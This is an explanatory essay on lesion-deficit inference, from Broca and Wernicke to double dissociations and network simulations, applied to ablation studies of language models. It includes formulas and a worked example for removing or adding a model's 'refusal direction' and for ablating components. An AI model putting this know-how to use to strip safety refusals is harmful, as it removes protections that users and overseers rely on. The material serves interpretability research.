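# Lesion logic and the location of refusal in language models: necessity, sufficiency and compensation after ablation

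## What is lesion logic, and what counts as a lesion in a language model?

Lesion logic, or lesion-deficit inference, means working out what a part of a system does from what the system loses when that part is damaged. Neurologists drew much of the first map of the human brain this way, from patients with strokes, tumours and gunshot wounds. Researchers now apply the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by switching off a piece of a model, running the model again and recording what has changed. Some of this work concerns refusal, the behaviour in which a model declines to help with a harmful request. If refusal disappears when one piece is switched off, a researcher might conclude that refusal is located in that piece. Neurologists have argued about inferences like this since the 1860s, and they worked out rules for drawing them.

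### Two patients

In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca, in *Loss of Speech, Chronic Softening and Partial Destruction*, described a patient at the Bicêtre hospital who had lost his speech twenty-one years before. The man answered every question with "tan, tan", and people at the hospital knew him only by that name. He could move his tongue and face freely. He understood almost everything people said to him, gave numbers by opening and closing his fingers, and could read the time off a watch to the second. He died within days of coming into Broca's care. At the autopsy Broca found a cavity in the left frontal lobe big enough to hold a hen's egg, and he concluded that the damage there had caused the loss of speech.

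Carl Wernicke, a 26-year-old German physician, published the counterpart in 1874. According to O'Sullivan, Brownsett and Copland (2019), in *Language and language disorders*, he described ten patients but got the idea of a second language area from just one, a 75-year-old woman who understood so little speech that some people thought she was deaf. Her only focal lesion was in the uppermost fold of the left temporal lobe. People with damage in that region typically still speak fluently, but what they say has little meaning and may include invented words.

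Doctors call a language disorder of this kind aphasia. Tan's case on its own is a single dissociation, in which a lesion impairs one ability (producing speech) and spares another (understanding it). In a longer paper of the same year, Broca concluded that a faculty which "can perish alone" must be independent of related faculties. He also explained in advance how to test whether speech had a specific location in the brain. If the lesions that abolished speech always fell in the same fold, speech was located there, but if they could fall in any fold, it had no specific location.

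Opponents of the view that speech depends on the frontal lobes cited patients with deep frontal damage who could talk until they died. Broca's colleague Auburtin replied that those lesions had destroyed only part of the frontal lobes and might have missed the part that mattered. The same two interpretations apply when a researcher ablates part of a language model and sees no change. The behavior may not depend on the region being tested, or the ablation may have missed the part of that region that matters.

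A single dissociation is weaker evidence for two separate abilities than it looks. Fellows (2012), in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*, gives the standard reason: two tests may draw on the same ability and differ only in difficulty, so some patients fail the hard one and pass the easy one. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs ability X and spares Y, and another impairs Y and spares X. Broca's and Wernicke's patients became the textbook example. Difficulty alone can hardly explain this pattern, since the same test would have to be harder for the first group and easier for the second.

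The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber coined the term "double dissociation" in 1955. According to Hurvich, Jameson and Rosenblith (1987), in *Hans-Lukas Teuber*, he wanted a check on claims that a particular lesion had caused a particular deficit. He also brought large matched control groups into the study of brain injury. He compared veterans who had penetrating head wounds with veterans who had peripheral nerve wounds. Both groups had been through war and injury, but only the first had brain damage. The equivalent control in a language model is a lesion of the same size and kind in parts that nobody thinks matter.

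The founding pair is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. Tremblay and Brambati (2024), in *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*, note that a reanalysis almost 150 years later showed damage in Tan and a second patient beyond the fold Broca had named. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that people with Broca-type speech often have trouble understanding sentences such as "The boy that the girl is chasing is short", so their comprehension is not intact. Researchers also disagree about what even a clean double dissociation can show.

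Lesions are still useful in the age of brain scanners because a scan shows only what accompanies a behaviour. Fellows gives the example of a gambler playing blackjack. A brain area that is active during a risky bet may be involved in weighing the odds or in making the gambler's heart pound. Testing whether a patient who lacks the area can still make the bet helps to settle which it is. Similarly, researchers can find many activity patterns inside a model that accompany harmful requests, but they have to interfere with those patterns to learn which ones matter to refusal.

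### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it rather than replacing it, which is why researchers call the running vector at each token the residual stream.

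A layer makes two additions. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, with xᵢ for the residual stream at token number i:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step moves information between tokens through several attention heads that run in parallel. In each head, one pair of weight matrices determines how much weight each token gets, and another pair determines what the head takes from those tokens and writes into the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately, passing it through many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

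Attention at token i covers only tokens 1 to i, so a vector near the start of a request cannot reflect how the request ends. Chat models put a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's request and the reply. Arditi and colleagues take their measurements at these tokens, where the whole request is available and the reply has not begun.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) stress in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that attention and MLP outputs add up, as the plus signs in the two equations show. This makes lesions practical, because a researcher can change one contribution and leave the others as they were where the lesion is made. Every later layer, however, takes the altered sum as its input and may compute something different from it.

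### Refusal and how researchers count it

Developers train chat models to follow instructions but turn down harmful ones. A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Researchers measure a model's refusal rate by giving it a fixed set of requests, marking each reply as a refusal or not, and calculating the fraction that are refusals. If the model declines 94 of 100 harmful requests, the rate is 0.94.

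Replies are hard to score reliably. Arditi and colleagues have the model choose the most probable token at every step, so the wording isn't random, and count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method is quick but crude, because it counts gibberish as a non-refusal and counts a reply as a refusal even if an apology is followed by everything the user asked for. They therefore add a safety score, for which a second model, Llama Guard 2, labels each reply safe or unsafe. The two scores are most useful together, because a model whose replies contain neither stock refusals nor harmful content may be broken.

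Siu and colleagues instead report an attack success rate, the fraction of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply, as judged by a newer version of Llama Guard. Subtracting this rate from one does not give the refusal rate, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful.

### Lesioning a component

Ablation is a deliberate lesion in a model. Most literally, it targets a component, such as a layer, an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. The researcher lets the component run, then overwrites its output before later parts of the model can use it. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) lesion the weights instead. They set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the values in one weight matrix to zero to produce lesions of different severity, then score the model's text for symptoms of aphasia.

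Researchers have to replace the missing output with something, and they usually use one of three replacements. Suppose a head's output is a single number that is 4 on the harmful request being studied, averages 3 over a large mixed set of requests, and is 1 on a particular harmless request.

- Zero ablation puts in 0.
- Mean ablation puts in 3, the average.
- Resample ablation puts in 1, the head's actual output on another input.

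*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, even though it seems like the natural way to turn a head off. If a head's output is always between 1 and 5, the later layers have never received a 0 from it. Some of the damage from setting it to zero may come from that unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the head's information.

Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its usual states, but according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. In a study of refusal, if a researcher averages over harmful requests only, a head that detects harmfulness keeps its signal, because the signal is the same for every request in the average. The ablation will then seem to show that the head does nothing.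 The reference set has to include harmless requests for the ablation to remove that signal.

Mean ablation inserts one average activation, which may match no real input, while resample ablation inserts real activations one at a time and averages the effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice for that reason, though it is more work. The choice of replacement does not always change the answer, since Roll and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they replaced weights with their means instead of zeros.

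### Lesioning a direction

A model may encode a concept along a direction, a line in the space of possible activations, rather than in a single component. Many components can write to the same direction, and each can also write to others. A lesion to a direction can therefore remove part of the output of many components.

To find a candidate for refusal, Arditi and colleagues subtract one average from another. Take the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, average it over a set of harmful requests to get μ, and average it over a set of harmless requests to get ν. The difference-in-means vector is

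r = μ − ν

Each combination of layer and token yields its own r. The researchers choose one that reduces refusal when removed, causes refusal when added, and otherwise leaves the model's behavior largely unchanged. The refusal direction is therefore a difference between harmful and harmless requests that was selected for its effects, so they run the reported tests on requests not used in the selection.

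Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction. With r̂ for the vector r shrunk to length 1,

x′ = x − r̂ r̂ᵀx

The number r̂ᵀx is how far x extends along r̂, and multiplying r̂ by it gives the vector to subtract from x. Arditi and colleagues apply this subtraction at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could add the direction back.

Activation addition is the reverse test. It adds the direction, at its full original length, to see whether the behaviour appears:

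x′ = x + r

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic, though real activations have thousands of dimensions. Let the harmful average be μ = (5, 6) and the harmless average be ν = (2, 2). Then r = μ − ν = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 along r̂, and the harmless average has a component of 2.8.

A harmful request with activation x = (4, 7) has an extent along r̂ of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Directional ablation subtracts 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) and leaves (−0.8, 0.6), whose extent along r̂ is zero. The component at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. A harmless request at (3, 1) has an extent of 2.6. Activation addition moves it to (6, 5), with an extent of 7.6, close to the harmful average.

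The example shows an asymmetry between addition and ablation that is hard to see in the formulas. Addition moves a typical harmless activation to the usual value for harmful ones. Ablation moves a harmful activation to 0 rather than to 2.8, the usual value for harmless ones, and in this example neither kind of request normally produces a value of 0. Directional ablation is a zero ablation along one line, so the worry that zero is an arbitrary value applies to it too.

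An experiment can also combine components and directions. Siu and colleagues remove the refusal direction from the outputs of chosen attention and MLP blocks and leave the rest of those outputs intact. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses both levels to imitate aphasia, and describes them as the model's "hardware" and "software". Turning off certain attention heads made one model tell the story of Cinderella in fragments, much as in Broca's aphasia. Another model told it fluently but irrelevantly after the team added a direction derived from transcripts of patients with Wernicke's aphasia.

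### Lesioning a feature

A third kind of target is a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. The autoencoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each number by its own fixed direction and adding the results. Each entry in the list is a feature, and a person can often say what it responds to. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, place features with single neurons at the fine-grained end of what a researcher can intervene on.

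To lesion a feature, the researcher sets its value to zero before reconstructing the activation. This removes only the amount that the autoencoder attributes to that feature, whereas directional ablation along the same line would remove everything in that direction, whichever features contributed to it. The feature lesion is more selective, but its accuracy depends on the autoencoder. It will be flawed if the autoencoder splits one concept across five features or reconstructs the activation badly.

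### What a model allows that a patient does not

In *Methods matter*, Bell and Bultitude describe three things that limit what human lesions can show: where the damage falls, what the patient was like before it, and when the testing takes place. All three are less limiting in studies of language models.

A stroke follows the blood vessels, so the damage almost never matches the boundaries of the regions a scientist wants to study. Damage in one place also tends to occur with damage in certain others. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, show that these correlations cause the established method of mapping deficits point by point to put functions in the wrong location. In a language model, a researcher can zero one attention head in one layer and nothing else. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) describes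 this kind of removal as "exact, verifiable, and reproducible".

*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* classes human lesion studies as only quasi-experimental, because an earlier, unnoticed stroke might explain a patient's deficit. Few patients have taken the relevant test before their injury, whereas a model can answer the same hundred requests with and without the lesion. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the lesion caused any change in the answers.

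A lesion in a language model is also reversible. The Cinderella team found a set of heads whose joint ablation produced the target speech, then switched back on the heads that did not need to be ablated. They stopped when restoring any one of the heads still ablated would have pushed the result below their threshold. Neurologists cannot restore tissue damaged by a stroke to run the same test. They also have far fewer lesions to study. Teuber's series of brain-injured veterans, drawn from three wars, reached 520 people, while Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions in five models.

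Doctors usually test patients days, weeks or years after an injury, by which time the brain may have reorganised, but a model's weights stay as they are after a lesion unless someone trains the model further.

Even when researchers know exactly what they removed, they may not know what it did. Roll and colleagues warn that an ablated model can enter internal states unlike any it met in training, and they treat a lesion's effects as a "controlled stress test" rather than a readout of the part's normal job. The symptoms of their damaged models also formed patterns largely unlike those of human patients. Lesion studies of language models borrow a form of inference from studies of the brain, and that inference does not require the two systems to share an anatomy.

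### Necessary, sufficient, compensated, recovered

Under stated conditions, a part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour does not occur without it, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. The conditions include the requests the researcher used, the replacement value, and which other parts were working. Researchers test necessity by ablation, and sufficiency by activation addition or by copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into one without it. Arditi and colleagues conclude that their refusal direction is both necessary and sufficient.

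A component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two simple circuits, adapted here to refusal. In the first, the model refuses if either head A or head B detects harm. Head A is sufficient, because activating it alone on a harmless request causes a refusal, but it is not necessary, because the model still refuses through B when A is ablated. In the second, the model refuses only if both heads detect harm. Each head is necessary, because ablating either one stops the refusal, but neither is sufficient, because activating one alone does not cause a refusal. A researcher who only ablates one head at a time will miss both heads in the first circuit.

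"Sufficient" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. Siu and colleagues look for a set of components that is sufficient to reproduce the effect of removing the refusal direction everywhere. Intervening on such a set is enough to stop refusal, but testing whether the set is enough to produce refusal takes a different experiment.

The either-or model is a case of redundancy, in which more than one part or route can produce the same behaviour. Both routes exist before the lesion and need not change after it. Compensation is a response to the lesion, in which other parts immediately change their output and offset the loss, with no change in the weights. This can happen within a single run because later layers compute on the damaged layer's output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are normally inactive in a task but become active when the head that performs it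 is disrupted. Suppose a head adds 10 points to the model's tendency to refuse, and a backup head adds 6 once the first is removed. The researcher measures a loss of 4 points and underestimates the first head's contribution.

Recovery is slower than compensation and happens when later training changes the weights and restores a lost behaviour. In a patient tested months after a stroke, immediate rerouting is hard to distinguish from gradual relearning. The two are easy to distinguish in a model, because anything it still does on its first run after the lesion, before any further training, cannot be due to relearning. Refusal that returns only after further training has recovered, and it may then depend on different parts of the model than it did before.

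## What does a double dissociation show, and when does it mislead?

A single dissociation may mean only that one task is harder than the other. Suppose tasks X and Y draw on one shared resource, such as working memory in a person or a pool of neurons in a model. X needs 60% of it and Y needs 30%. A lesion that leaves 45% stops X and spares Y, although the two tasks don't use separate mechanisms.

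The psychologist Karl Lashley reported a similar case in 1930. Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, quotes Lashley's finding that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while lesions of up to 50% left a simpler maze habit intact. A rat missing 30% of its cortex would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one, wherever the damage was. This doesn't show that rats have a separate part of the brain for complex mazes.

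### What the reverse pattern rules out

Suppose a second lesion stops Y and spares X. Y fails only if less than 30% of the resource is left, and X survives only if at least 60% is left. No amount meets both conditions, so a system with one shared resource cannot produce both results.

A reverse pattern of this kind overturned a theory of memory. In the 1960s most psychologists thought information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything short-term memory needed and more. The patient HM fitted this model. After surgery on both temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington examined KF, who had suffered a severe head injury. Given two digits, KF could recall only the first, yet he learned new material at a normal rate. Her colleague Tim Shallice at first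 told her this was theoretically impossible. KF's case shifted support towards models in which information can also reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

Real scores are rarely all or nothing, and Shallice showed in 1988 that graded scores can imitate a double dissociation. Suppose tasks P and Q depend on a single resource. P holds up well under mild damage and then collapses, while Q declines steadily:

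| Lesion | Resource left | Score on P | Score on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Severe | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The mildly damaged patient does better than the severely damaged one on both tasks, as expected of a patient with more of the resource. Comparing the two tasks within each patient still suggests a double dissociation, because the mildly damaged patient does better on P than on Q and the severely damaged patient does better on Q than on P.

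Patient A must do better than patient B on task P, and B must do better than A on task Q. Davies calls this a double dissociation with cross-over, and one resource cannot produce it. Requiring each patient to score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other is not quite enough, because two scores can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off and differ only by chance.

Even with a cross-over, the argument assumes that having less of the resource never improves performance. That is reasonable for maze running or arithmetic, but a refusal rate can rise with damage. One of the models that Roll and colleagues lesioned was asked to describe a scene. It wrote a few sentences about a park and then added, "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request". A researcher who treats refusal as one of the two tasks has to check for such replies before using the resource argument.

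### Assumptions about the system

Cognitive neuropsychology aims to infer the structure of a healthy mind from patients, and this inference requires further assumptions. One is that the mind has somewhat independent components. Two others, which Alfonso Caramazza set out in 1986, concern differences between people and the effects of damage.

Universality is the assumption that all healthy people share the same basic mental architecture. HM and KF were different men, so their cases can be compared only if their memory systems were organised alike before the injuries. In a language model this assumption can hold exactly, because a researcher can make both lesions in copies of the same weights. It is uncertain again when the researcher generalises from one model to another.

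Subtractivity means that damage can remove components or connections but cannot add new ones. A patient who works around a problem by using intact abilities in a new way does not violate it. The undamaged parts should also work as before, as far as the damage allows. In 1994 Martha Farah objected to the assumption that damage has only local effects. In an interactive system each part depends on what it receives from others, so an undamaged part may behave abnormally. In one network she discussed, damage to units representing how things look also impaired knowledge of what living things do. That knowledge was not located in the damaged units, but it depended on them because so much of what the network stored about living things was visual. The same objection applies to transformers, since every later layer computes on the output of the damaged one.

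### Double dissociations without separate modules

A double dissociation can refute the claim that both tasks depend on a single process, but it does not establish that they depend on two separate modules, because many other explanations remain possible. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner make this argument in *What Can We Infer from Double Dissociations?* (2003).

A perfect double dissociation can occur even when neither module is specific to either task. Suppose tasks X and Y both use modules M1 and M2. Task X needs 80% of M1 and 20% of M2, while task Y needs 20% of M1 and 80% of M2. A lesion that leaves half of M1 stops X and spares Y, and a lesion that leaves half of M2 stops Y and spares X.

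Shallice gave an example of a double dissociation without separate modules. One patient has a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision but sees perfectly at 9 degrees, and another has the reverse. The visual field is continuous, so it would be odd to say that different systems handle vision at 9 and 15 degrees.

In 1995, David Plaut produced a double dissociation in a network that mapped a word's spelling to its meaning. Letter units sent activity through a layer of hidden units to semantic units, each of which stood for a feature of meaning. This pathway formed a rough version of the word's meaning. The semantic units also exchanged activity with a group of clean-up units, and this loop refined the rough version round by round until it matched the exact meaning.

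The network used every connection to read every word, so no part was reserved for concrete words such as "table" or abstract ones such as "truth". But concrete words had more semantic features, and those features tended to occur together. During training, the loop came to pull more strongly towards the meanings of concrete words than those of abstract ones.

Plaut then lesioned the network in two ways:

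1. He removed 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units, which degraded the rough first version of the meaning. The loop could still pull many concrete words to the right meaning, but its pull on abstract words was weaker. Reading of abstract words suffered badly and reading of concrete words much less.
2. He removed 70% of the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units, which weakened the loop itself. Concrete words relied on the loop more, and this time they suffered more.

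Both patterns occur in patients. The double dissociation correctly shows that the two sets of connections have different functions, since one produces a first estimate and the other corrects it. But a neurologist who saw the two damaged networks might name the parts after the tasks, and wrongly conclude that one lesion had hit the store of abstract words and the other the store of concrete words.

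Christopher Kello and colleagues built a network in which changing a single number produced both patterns. The number multiplied the input to the hidden units, and the team kept it at 1 during training. When they later lowered it, the network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rules it had learned. Raising it had the reverse effect. The resource argument does not exclude this case, because moving the number in either direction from its best value harms performance.

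In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett argued that random damage to a network with a single route could produce a double dissociation. Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow tested this in 2006. They trained one network to form the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of the connections. Their strictest standard for a dissociation required a copy to keep at least 95% of its original performance on one kind of word and no more than 50% on the other. By that standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs but lost irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse.

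So the double dissociation did occur, but it depended on a single copy out of 13,720. If a researcher picks two damaged copies at random, the chance that they form the pair is

2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million.

A researcher who searches every possible pair will find 126 double dissociations. Researchers can make thousands of lesions in a language model, so a double dissociation between two lesions chosen in advance is much stronger evidence than the most striking one from a large search.

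### Davies's reply

Davies accepts these counterexamples but denies that they undermine the method. In his view, neuropsychologists infer separate modules as the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do with other evidence. The counterexamples would undermine the method if it relied on a rule that a double dissociation logically implies two modules, but he thinks it never did. He remarks that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much", although reaction times don't logically entail any theory either.

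Davies's account is a good description of how the inference should work, but it is perhaps generous about how people have used it. Teuber wrote in 1955 that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. By 1988, Shallice was complaining that people had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate systems as "almost having the force of a logical inference".

It can also be made quantitative. Let T₁ be the theory that both tasks use one route, T₂ the theory that they use two, and D the observed double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

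Pr(T₂|D) / Pr(T₁|D) = [Pr(D|T₂) / Pr(D|T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The last ratio is how much more likely the two-route theory was than T₁ before the observation. The ratio before it is how much better the two-route theory predicts the observation than T₁ does. Plunkett and Bandelow's study gives an estimate of about 1.3 in a million for Pr(D|T₁) when lesions are chosen at random. Davies points out that estimating Pr(D|T₂) would require a similar experiment on a network with two routes.

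Suppose such an experiment gave 1 in 1,000. The double dissociation would then multiply the odds in favour of two routes by about 770. If other evidence had already made one route 1,000 times more likely than two, one route would still be slightly more likely.

The two halves of a double dissociation may not be equally common, and their relative frequency is also evidence. In Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route network, one half was more than a hundred times rarer than the other. A network with a separate route for each kind of verb might produce a more even balance. Reporting how many lesions produced each pattern is therefore more informative than reporting only that both patterns exist.

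Lesion location also matters. Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have damage in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists, who were more interested in the mind than the brain, usually dropped that condition. Plunkett and Bandelow said that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the lesions do not overlap, and Davies agrees. In a language model, it is easy to check whether two lesions overlap.

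### Lesions in a machine that people designed

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the method on a system that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and recorded which games still started.

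Disabling some transistors stopped all three games, disabling others stopped none, and some transistors each stopped exactly one game when disabled. One transistor was necessary for Donkey Kong but not for Space Invaders, and another for Space Invaders but not for Donkey Kong. By the usual reasoning, the chip contains a Donkey Kong part and a Space Invaders part.

The chip has no part dedicated to either game. The games are programs, and the transistors do elementary jobs such as helping to add two numbers. If only one game uses a particular operation while starting up, losing a transistor involved in that operation stops only that game. The lesion results were accurate, and the two transistors did have different jobs, but the choice of tasks suggested names for those jobs that had nothing to do with the chip's design.

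The same thing could happen in a language model if a researcher's categories do not match its internal operations. Researchers can guard against this by using many different tasks for each supposed ability. If a lesion impairs grammar in eight tests and spares arithmetic in nine, it is harder to argue that the lesion only removed an operation that one test happened to need.

### Grammar and reasoning in language models

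In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found half of a double dissociation in ten models, using a good matched control. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words and picked out the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Ablating the most selective 0.125% of units caused a large drop on language tests, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect. When they ablated 1% of units this way, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with nonsense. After a random lesion of the same size, most of the models shown in the paper still finished the sentence correctly.

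The control shows that the selected units matter more to language than typical units do, but not that they matter only to language. To show that, the researchers also needed to find units that support other abilities but not language. They looked for units specialised for reasoning and for social understanding, using similar contrasts from neuroscience, and found them in only a few of the models.

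Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found the full pattern. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each task, they estimated how much every MLP neuron contributed to the difference between the answers and selected the top 0.1% of neurons.

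They then ablated the neurons they had found with one task and tested the model on another. The ablation gave each neuron the value it would have had on the other problem in the pair, which makes it a form of resample ablation. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. The average drops in accuracy were as follows:

| Neurons ablated | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
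| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain this table, because all the lesions removed the same fraction of neurons, the models were about equally good at the four domains beforehand, and the effects cross over. The team also chose the neurons with one task and measured the damage on different ones, so the test was not circular. The models' writing showed the same pattern. After a language lesion they made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before, and after a physical-reasoning lesion they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

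"Modular" is still a strong word for what the team found. Two tasks in the same domain shared on average only 12.9% of their most important neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The important neurons for all four domains also lay mostly in the same middle-to-late layers, so the domains differ much more in which neurons they use than in where those neurons are.

It is also possible that the neurons track subject matter rather than ability, since physical problems mention lakes and metals while social ones mention feelings. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an old model that can represent such words but failed their reasoning tasks. Its neurons showed a division between language and everything else, but none among the three kinds of reasoning. Vocabulary alone is therefore unlikely to explain the finer divisions in the larger models.

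Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, varied the vocabulary and the ability separately. Some tasks required the same calculation in two notations, "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". Others asked the model only to spell out the same expression in words, without calculating it. Five models relied on similar sets of connections for both notations, but on different sets for calculating and spelling out.

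Kisako and colleagues also tested the sets by keeping the connections they had found for one task and replacing the signals on all other connections with those from a version of the problem that had a different answer. They then measured how much of the model's performance on a second task survived. The connections for arithmetic did not support the language tasks, even when a language task required the model to work out which words belonged together, much as one works out which part of a sum to do first. The ablations show that tasks in one domain survive without the neurons for another, and the substitution test adds that the connections for one domain are not enough to perform tasks in the other.

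### "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions

The evidence that language itself has separate parts is weaker. Several teams have tried to make language models reproduce the two classic aphasias, one with halting speech and the other with fluent but empty speech.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two models on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They ranked the models' parts by how much each contributed to learning each style, then disabled the top-ranked ones. This caused a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than random lesions of the same size.

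The random lesions control well for the amount of damage, but they do not test whether the "Broca" parts differ from the "Wernicke" parts. Testing that requires comparing the two lesions symptom by symptom. Wang and colleagues summarise performance with the Aphasia Quotient, a clinical score from 0 to 100 that combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so a patient who cannot speak and one who cannot understand may get the same total.

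Roll and colleagues compared the symptoms of lesions to attention and to MLP blocks. The two were about equally severe, with at least one symptom in 56.8% and 59.4% of replies respectively. MLP lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, and attention lesions to problems with fluency and the form of words. This difference remained when the team compared only lesions with similar total numbers of symptoms, so severity does not explain it. But it was small, about two percentage points even for the symptoms that differed most. The type of lesion shifted the mix of symptoms, but the result was far from the loss of one ability with another left intact.

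The mixtures also didn't look much like human aphasia. Unclear meaning affected 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the models' texts, while repetition loops affected 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the models'. In a smaller set that clinicians had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. When Roll and colleagues searched for lesions whose effects resembled one type of aphasia more than another, they found some, but these resemblances were much smaller than the differences from patients.

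In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used a model's design to predict how damage would affect its picture naming. They reasoned that a model that produces text has no stage for assembling the sounds of a word. They therefore predicted that a damaged model would have trouble with the same pictures as patients with aphasia when the patients' errors came from choosing the wrong word, such as "dog" for "cat", but not when the errors came from sound, such as "mat" for "cat". They added random noise to a model's weights and compared its responses with those of 88 patients on 175 pictures. Six of eight response types, including correct answers, matched moderately, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two that did not match were sound-related word errors and invented words unrelated to the target.

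This fits the prediction, but it has the form of a single dissociation. The two types might have failed to match for some other reason, such as noisier measurements. A third type, invented words that sound like the target, did match, but the team had made no firm prediction about it. A model with a sound stage and no stage for choosing words would supply the other half of a double dissociation.

The Cinderella experiments in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* are the clearest warning that a double dissociation can mislead. A program trained on patients' transcripts scored the stories and guided the search for attention heads to ablate. The search often found both a "Broca" and a "Wernicke" lesion in the same model, which looks like a textbook double dissociation.

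The lesions overlapped heavily. If two lesions remove L₁ and L₂ heads at random from a model with N heads, they share L₁ × L₂ / N heads on average. In one model with 896 heads, the "Broca" lesion removed 372 and the "Wernicke" lesion removed 228. They shared 220 heads, compared with about 95 expected by chance. Over 13 such pairs, the lesions shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance.

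Part of that overlap came from the search method. Ablating some heads on their own did not change the score, and both searches added these tied heads in the same order. Without them, the lesions still shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance. They overlapped because a head that made a story more Broca-like when ablated alone usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a typical rank correlation of 0.93. The searches mostly found general damage to language, and whether it was Broca-like or Wernicke-like depended on the particular combination of heads.

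That combination was fragile. For most heads in a typical lesion, restoring that one head's normal output while the model read the prompt removed the aphasia-like speech. But 80% of the resulting answers were machine gibberish, and only 13% resembled healthy speech. If the lesion had only removed an ability, restoring a healthy part should have moved the model towards normal.

The type of aphasia also did not carry over to other prompts. When the lesioned models were given a different story task and five general questions, the "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions still damaged the answers, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type. The lesions had produced a contrast between two answers to one prompt, unlike Broca's aphasia in a patient, which is present in any story the patient tells.

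When the team added a "Broca" or "Wernicke" direction to undamaged models, the same program recognised the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 when the team lesioned heads in those models. The two directions were very similar, but after the team removed what they shared with aphasic speech in general, the remainders pointed away from each other. In these models, the difference between the two types was easier to find as a small difference between directions than as two separate groups of heads.

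## Does the model stop refusing when a part is removed?

Researchers have tried to stop models from refusing by removing either a direction or attention heads. The results for directions are fairly consistent, but those for single heads seem to contradict each other, partly because "removing" a head can mean two different things.

### Removing the refusal direction

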